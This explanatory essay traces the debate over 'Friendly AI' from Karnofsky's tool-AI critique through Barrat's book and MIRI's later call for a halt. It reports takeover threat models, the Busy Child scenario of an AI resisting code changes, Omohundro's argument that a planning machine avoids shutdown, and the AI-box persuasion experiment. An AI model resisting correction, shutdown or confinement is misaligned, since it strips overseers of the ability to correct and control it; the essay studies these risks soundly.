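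Yudkowsky answered in June 2012 that a tool AI was less simple than it sounded. It might recommend a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer when no human could check that the protein would fold as promised. The programmers could require plans that people understand, but they would then have to define a good explanation, and they could get the definition wrong. In an example he borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to be rid of a disease, and the AI truthfully reports that death is certain and near. The patient then commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

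Karnofsky's tool was not supposed to choose its reports by their effects on the user, so this example counts against it only if writing a good explanation requires such a choice, as it might for a plan that nobody could follow unaided. Yudkowsky also pointed out that a lot of software acts without asking a human, because waiting for an answer would take too long. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, for example, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. In any case, he thought a safe tool would need the same specialists as a safe agent.

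In the comments, Karnofsky tried to make the idea precise with a tool version of AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI predicts with a huge mixture of programs, and that its users would have no idea how those programs represented the world. Karnofsky thought ordinary software developers solved similar problems all the time by building good interfaces.

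Muehlhauser worried mainly about incentives. Even if the first six teams built only tools, the seventh could build an agent. Karnofsky had heard versions of this argument before and was not persuaded by it. He argued that a programmer reckless enough to release an agent to gain power would be unlikely to slow down to use a theory of Friendliness, so the remedy was security measures to stop such people.

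### The institute's scenario and its record

Karnofsky also thought that the institute's scenario depended on too many things going a particular way. Specialised AIs might change the world so much before AGI arrived that any theory written in 2012 would be useless, or programmers might find that making software intelligent and making it helpful were the same job. He saw a more than 90% chance that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would end up looking meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant.

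Muehlhauser replied with an argument that did not depend on a hard takeoff. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks, that they will not necessarily do what people like, and that research that could improve the odds should start now because it may take a long time. This is a good answer to Karnofsky, but it supports only the advice to start early. In the discussion under *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, Muehlhauser also explained why he did not just want a ban on AI research. He wrote that inspectors can track the rare materials needed for nuclear weapons, but AI research needs only a few computers, and nobody could tell dangerous code from other code. MIRI now advocates the kind of halt he thought could not be enforced.

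Karnofsky's last objection was to the institute itself, which he said had few publications and no impressive endorsements, and whose supporters seemed to think themselves unusually rational without much achievement to show for it. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget. Muehlhauser conceded most of this. He listed improvements since September 2011, including a strategic plan, a donor database and closer checks on the bank accounts, and remarked that such measures were "literally from the Nonprofits for Dummies book". He blamed their earlier absence on a lapse of rationality more than on a shortage of money. These failings don't affect whether the thesis was true, but they were a fair objection to a plan that relied on this organisation getting ahead of everyone else.

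### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

Karnofsky (2016), in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, wrote that he had gone from sceptic to advocate of funding work on AI risk. He had assumed that AI experts ignored the institute because they had strong counterarguments, possibly his own distinction between tools and agents. In Open Philanthropy's longer account, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind Over the Last Several Years*, he wrote that he began to doubt this after moving to San Francisco in 2013 and meeting more people in the field. AI researchers seemed to him largely uninterested in the subject, or afraid that discussing it would make them look unserious, without necessarily having concrete reasons to dismiss the risks. When Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014 with a message much like the institute's, Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore or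 dismiss it. Some took it seriously, and he saw none of them use the tool argument against it.

He had changed his mind about the technology too. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools, and deep learning seemed to make it very hard to see how a system reached its answers. He still thought the tool approach had some potential. He also thought MIRI had become better run. None of these reasons addresses his first objection, that even a carefully checked Friendly agent would probably be a disaster. In the same year, Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that Open Philanthropy, the funder he helped run, would make the subject a major priority.

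### The predictions and the systems built since

Hanson was closer to right about the number of projects. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One*, name GPT-5.4, Grok-4.20 and Claude Opus 4.6, general models that three companies released in February and March 2026. Abilities have risen over a long series of such releases, much as Goertzel expected, and no single project has left the others behind. But Singer and Garzino Demo complain that developers mostly try to build one maximally powerful model instead of a community of models that work together, which fits Hanson's picture less well.

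Yudkowsky did better at predicting what kind of AI would work. He had dismissed Cyc, a vast database of facts and logical rules written by hand, while Hanson viewed it favourably. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, lists this among the predictions that are easy to judge, and today's leading models learn from data rather than relying on hand-written rules. When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed projects that had made progress by using 10,000 specialised chips at once, Yudkowsky said he had expected Hanson's arguments against fast scaling to fail, but not so early.

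The institute also had the stronger argument about tools. Early chatbots were fairly close to what Karnofsky described, but companies then connected the same kind of model to web browsers and computers, and people now widely use the resulting systems as agents. Karnofsky was right that working out an action and carrying it out are separate steps, but that separation also makes it easy to turn a tool into an agent, since anyone who has the tool can add the second step. Companies did this mostly because agents are commercially useful, as Muehlhauser had predicted. They also employ people to work on alignment, which Karnofsky had not expected of anyone who released an agent.

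Developers train a network on a huge amount of text and then train its behaviour with examples and feedback, testing as they go. No company derived its models from a theory of Friendliness. The developers' approach is much closer to Goertzel's method than to the institute's, and it lets researchers study real systems, as he hoped, instead of only arguing about imagined ones.

Karnofsky's guess that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would come to look unimportant has held up poorly. Making software intelligent was not enough to make it helpful, and developers have had to train for helpful behaviour separately. By early 2015 Karnofsky had come to see misaligned AI values as a real risk.

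These failures did not lead to catastrophe, and developers could study them and try again, which is the feedback that Karnofsky and Goertzel said any safe approach would need. But the institute's main prediction is about an AI so far beyond people that it could stop them from correcting it, and nobody has built one. Gradual progress up to the human level does not rule out a faster rise afterwards, which Goertzel considered possible. Testing the prediction directly would mean taking the risk it describes, so researchers have to extrapolate from weaker models. They have reason to be careful, because an AI that no longer needs human approval would be in a very different situation from any it had met in training.

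In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson told AI Impacts that people should usually wait for a problem to appear in a substantial form before working on it, though there could be exceptions. The institute always argued that AI is an exception, because people might not be able to recover from the first serious failure.

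## Barrat's "Our Final Invention" and the spread of the thesis

The American documentary filmmaker James Barrat published *Our Final Invention* on 1 October 2013. Before then, most people who knew of the thesis had come across it in the institute's writing or at its events.

### From mailing lists to the textbook

Yudkowsky argued for Friendly AI first on futurist mailing lists, including SL4, which he ran, and later on blogs. In 2009 his posts became the founding material of LessWrong. His writing also brought the institute some of its staff. According to *Looking into the Future*, a reprint of part of Barrat's book in the newspaper Greater Kashmir, Michael Vassar had read Yudkowsky online for years before they met in 2003. Vassar had been thinking of working on the dangers of nanotechnology, but turned to AI and became the institute's president.

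The institute also ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that began in 2006. *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* (Bailey, 2007) gives the attendance of the second summit as about 600. The institute invited sceptics too, including people who thought it was an apocalyptic cult.

One of the people it convinced was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, who became a donor. In May 2011 Karnofsky phoned him to ask what the institute had achieved. In the edited transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*), Tallinn says he knows little about its research and that its most important contribution by far was to point out the problem. He put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster in double digits and compared the work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who was also on the call and now runs the AI company Anthropic, wasn't sure there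 was a bomb. He thought the ideas of friendly and unfriendly AI were so vague that they might not apply to whatever actually happened.

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which cites Yudkowsky on designing for friendliness from the start, introduced the idea to students who might never have visited LessWrong. But someone can follow that advice without accepting a rule against building AGI. Tallinn did support the institute's plan, and wrote to Karnofsky that its research made it more likely that somebody would build a Friendly AI first, though the danger had impressed him most.

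### Barrat's version of the thesis

Barrat became interested in AI in 2000, when he interviewed the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and the novelist Arthur C. Clarke for a television film about *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He told Smithsonian magazine, in *What Happens When Artificial Intelligence Turns On Us?*, that Kurzweil and Brooks were optimistic, while Clarke expected people to lose a struggle for survival with superintelligent machines. For the book he interviewed Vassar, the AI developer Steve Omohundro and many others, and exchanged e-mails with Yudkowsky. The institute features heavily in the book. According to *Upcoming book*, a LessWrong thread, Barrat said the institute had changed its name just in time for him to update the manuscript.

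Barrat begins *Our Final Invention* with a story about an AI whose makers call it the Busy Child. It rewrites its own program every few minutes, and each rewrite makes it 3% more intelligent. The makers disconnect it from the internet as a precaution. Two days later it is a thousand times more intelligent than any human.

The arithmetic works. Starting from human level, the AI would need about 234 rewrites, or one every 12 minutes. But the story depends on each gain staying at 3%, and Barrat gives no reason in that chapter to expect this. If each gain were 1% smaller than the one before (3%, then 2.97%, and so on), the AI would never exceed about 20 times its starting level.

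The makers now wonder whether it is too late to program the AI to be friendly. Barrat thinks it is, because the AI would probably let people change its code only if it was certain the change would help it reach its goals. He concludes that when people consider developing technology that leads to artificial superintelligence (ASI), "the issue of its disposition to humans should be solved first".

That is very close to the institute's thesis. Barrat refers to ASI rather than AGI, but he calls AGI the bridge to ASI, so the difference is small. A bigger problem is that he doesn't say whether each project has to wait or the whole world does. Later in the chapter he only advises starting early, writing that extinction is likely "if we do not begin preparing very, very carefully now".

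Barrat presents the institute's position mainly through Vassar, who wanted people to develop AGI with far more caution than Ebola or plutonium requires. According to Hopper's review, also called *Our Final Invention*, Vassar considered ensuring friendliness the only responsible way to develop AI, and Barrat asked what would happen if the AI found its restrictions inefficient and erased them. This is a good objection to relying on restrictions, but Yudkowsky had wanted an AI that needed no restrictions.

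Barrat also describes Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment, in which Yudkowsky played a captive AI and tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing him. He won three of the five games, with at most thousands of dollars at stake. The results are a reason not to rely on confinement to control an AI, though five games are too few to estimate how often persuasion would work.

### Why he doubted that anyone would solve it in time

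Like Hibbard ten years earlier, Barrat worried about who was paying for AI. He told Smithsonian magazine that many developers won contracts from DARPA, the US military's research agency, and didn't want to raise issues they considered political. He writes in the book that 56 countries had battlefield robots or were developing them. Ronald Bailey, who had reported from the 2007 Summit, wrote in his review for Reason, *Is Skynet Inevitable?*, that much of DARPA's research was aimed at weapons. A customer who wants a machine to harm certain people is unlikely to pay for one that acts for everyone's benefit.

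Barrat expected commercial competition to be just as strong. In the Smithsonian interview he imagined thousands of artificial brains, each as good as a person with a PhD, working around the clock on drugs or weapons, and asked who wouldn't want to buy that.

Barrat's most original evidence concerns I. J. Good, who had written in 1965 that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from the book, Barrat describes visiting Good's friends after Good's death. One of them gave him an autobiographical note that Good had written in 1998 but never read aloud. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should now read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. "He thinks we are lemmings," Good wrote of himself. The note is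 a striking find, but Good's only argument in it is competition.

Barrat told the magazine that moral norms differ between cultures and change over time, so people can't agree on what to program. Yudkowsky had meant his 2004 proposal to get around this disagreement, which he considered less urgent than the technical problems. Barrat's example is easier for a general reader to grasp, but the institute found other parts of the problem harder.

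In the extract from his book, Barrat also gave a technical reason for doubt. He wrote that nobody understands what happens inside an artificial neural network, so such systems can never be verifiably safe, and that they would probably play a big role in AGI. He was right about their importance, since today's leading models are neural networks. Yudkowsky was less absolute about learning systems. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), he said he would be basically happy to use a well-understood statistical learning algorithm in a Friendly AI if it only formed beliefs and made no policy decisions. He was much more nervous about programs that had evolved and that nobody understood.

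Accounts differ on what Barrat found about AI developers' attitudes. According to Reason, he said that most leading research organisations were entirely oblivious to the problem. But *Artificial intelligence* (Miller, 2013), a Washington Post column based on an interview with Barrat, reports that everyone he spoke to knew about the risk and nobody spent any time on it. Many assumed they could build friendly AI, but most admitted when pressed that this was wishful thinking. The two accounts suggest different remedies. Publicity might help people who have never heard of a danger, but it probably does less for people who already know about it and have a contract to finish.

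Barrat wanted more publicity, a partnership between governments and companies modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and a conference like the one at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s, where geneticists agreed on safety rules for recombinant DNA. Those geneticists had suspended their research first, so his own example includes a pause. Yet Bailey reports that Barrat rejected relinquishment as infeasible, as Yudkowsky had in 2001. This leaves a gap in his case, because if careless projects are likely to win and nobody can make them stop, his rule that the problem must be solved first depends on those projects choosing to wait.

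### How reviewers received the book

People close to the institute praised *Our Final Invention*. On the publisher's page, Vassar calls it a *Silent Spring* for the twenty-first century, and Tallinn, Muehlhauser and even Hibbard endorse it.

Seth Baum, who studied catastrophic risks and was an unpaid adviser to MIRI, reviewed Barrat's book for Scientific American in "Our Final Invention: Is AI the Defining Issue for Humanity?" He admired its explanations and interviews but counted only about half a chapter on what anyone could do. The book therefore risks leaving readers frightened and with little to act on. Baum pointed out that most AI researchers dismissed the idea of an AI takeover. He was less sure than Barrat that it would happen, but thought that even a small chance deserved serious attention and that people had to get AI right "ahead of time". Unlike Barrat, he thought measures to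 stop people from building dangerous AI could work, since nobody gains from human extinction.

The psychologist Gary Marcus, writing in the New Yorker, questioned whether every sufficiently complex system with goals must try to preserve itself and acquire resources. He noted that existing AI had no such drives, though he conceded that machines' goals might change as they became smarter. But Barrat's argument, which he took largely from Omohundro, doesn't depend on a built-in drive. A machine that plans ahead has a reason to avoid being switched off whatever its goal, because it can't reach the goal once it is off. The programs of 2013 did little planning of that kind, so they were weak evidence either way.

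James C. Banks, in the Washington Examiner's *Man vs. Machine*, argued that machines will always have to get their drive from people unless someone invents a fully self-conscious one. That may be true, but it doesn't make them safe, since a machine given a badly stated goal can pursue it too effectively.

The sharpest criticism came from Peter (2014), in another review titled *Our Final Invention*, on the blog Bayesian Investor. He thought Barrat dismissed the many AI experts who disagreed as unable or unwilling to think clearly, and was not curious enough about their reasons. In Peter's experience, critics who ignored one step of Yudkowsky's argument had often considered and rejected a different step, so they saw no need to discuss the rest. He thought the weakest claim was that an AGI might become superintelligent within hours, which many people who had worked on AGI considered too improbable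 to deserve much attention. He wanted Barrat to discuss an AGI that took years to become superintelligent, and to say whether someone who saw a 1% chance of the first AGI conquering the world should worry.

This is a serious fault in a book meant to persuade. Someone who doubts a fast takeoff can still accept much of the case, but Barrat gives that reader little help. He wrote for, and reached, people who had never thought about the subject.

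In *The human era is ending*, Gray (2023) called the book prescient when a new edition came out that year, but he saw "no chance of any pause" because companies and governments were competing. He added that humanity can't take control of AI because humanity doesn't exist as a collective agent. Yudkowsky had made the same objection to Bill Joy's use of "we" in 2001, but by 2023 he wanted a worldwide halt.

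### MIRI gives up on solving it first

In October 2013, the month Barrat's book came out, Yudkowsky summed up MIRI's mission for Karnofsky and others as "just go do it", according to Open Philanthropy. He had never had much hope of persuading a reckless AGI project to use MIRI's results at the last minute. He thought the project that succeeded would need to have worked with safety in mind from the start. The next year the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which presented many of the same arguments more academically.

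MIRI's research did not keep up with AI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a post from 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky wrote that "humanity isn't going to solve the alignment problem, or even try very hard". In its January 2024 strategy update, MIRI judged that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. It put policy and public communication ahead of research, and asked governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

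MIRI now accepted something like Shane Legg's 2008 forecast that AGI would probably arrive before a solution to Friendliness. Legg had wanted to do the best he could in the time available, but MIRI wanted more time, and the only way to get it was to stop everybody from building AGI. MIRI still believed that a solution had to come first, but it had given up on finding it itself and winning the race.

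On 16 September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* describes the book and its publicity as something MIRI had never tried before. Discussing the book in *EP 327* of Rutt's podcast, Soares argued that developers grow AI models instead of designing them, that goodness is a narrow target, and that governments should ban the race to superintelligence.

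Reviewers objected to the book's certainty, among other things. *Book Review*, which is sympathetic, interprets the title as a claim about superintelligence built with anything like current techniques under anything like present conditions. Its author agrees with that claim but would add "probably" before "dies". Peter titled his post about the book "Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence". Omitting "probably" affects the book's credibility more than its recommendation, since few people would accept even a one-in-five chance of extinction in exchange for faster progress. The omission matters more to someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and thinks a ban would be costly or dangerous to enforce.

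Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics If Someone Builds It Will We All Die* does not judge whether everyone would die, because experts disagree too much. It agrees with the book it reviews that developers and governments are being reckless, but doubts that anyone can delay superintelligence everywhere until alignment is guaranteed. The institute once had the same doubt. In 2012, Muehlhauser wrote that AI research needed only a few computers. The leading models now depend on huge data centres that inspectors could find, so a ban looks somewhat more practical. But if computing keeps getting cheaper, smaller groups will eventually be able to do the same work, as Yudkowsky warned in 2001.

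Barrat published his second book on AI, *The Intelligence Explosion*, on the same day. Its contents list in the library record (Barrat 2025) includes a chapter on the alignment problem, after three on the intelligence explosion itself. In his summary for Next Big Idea Club, he warns that a superintelligence could be catastrophic if its goals "aren't perfectly lined up with what's good for humans". This restates the older argument from the fragility of value. Publishers Weekly reports that he also accuses technology companies of chaining themselves to systems they can't fully control. In 2013 he had been warning mostly about machines that nobody had built, but by 2025 he could point to products that millions of people used.

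### Making development conditional on safety

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn co-founded, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably".

The statement keeps the worldwide rule but tests for agreement among scientists instead of a solution to alignment. Agreement is easier to verify, but the scientists could all be wrong. The requirement for public support is new, and closer to Hibbard's politics than to anything the institute wrote in its early years. The statement also allows companies to build AGI as long as they stop short of superintelligence. That would do little to reassure anyone who expects a hard takeoff, because the AGI might become superintelligent anyway.
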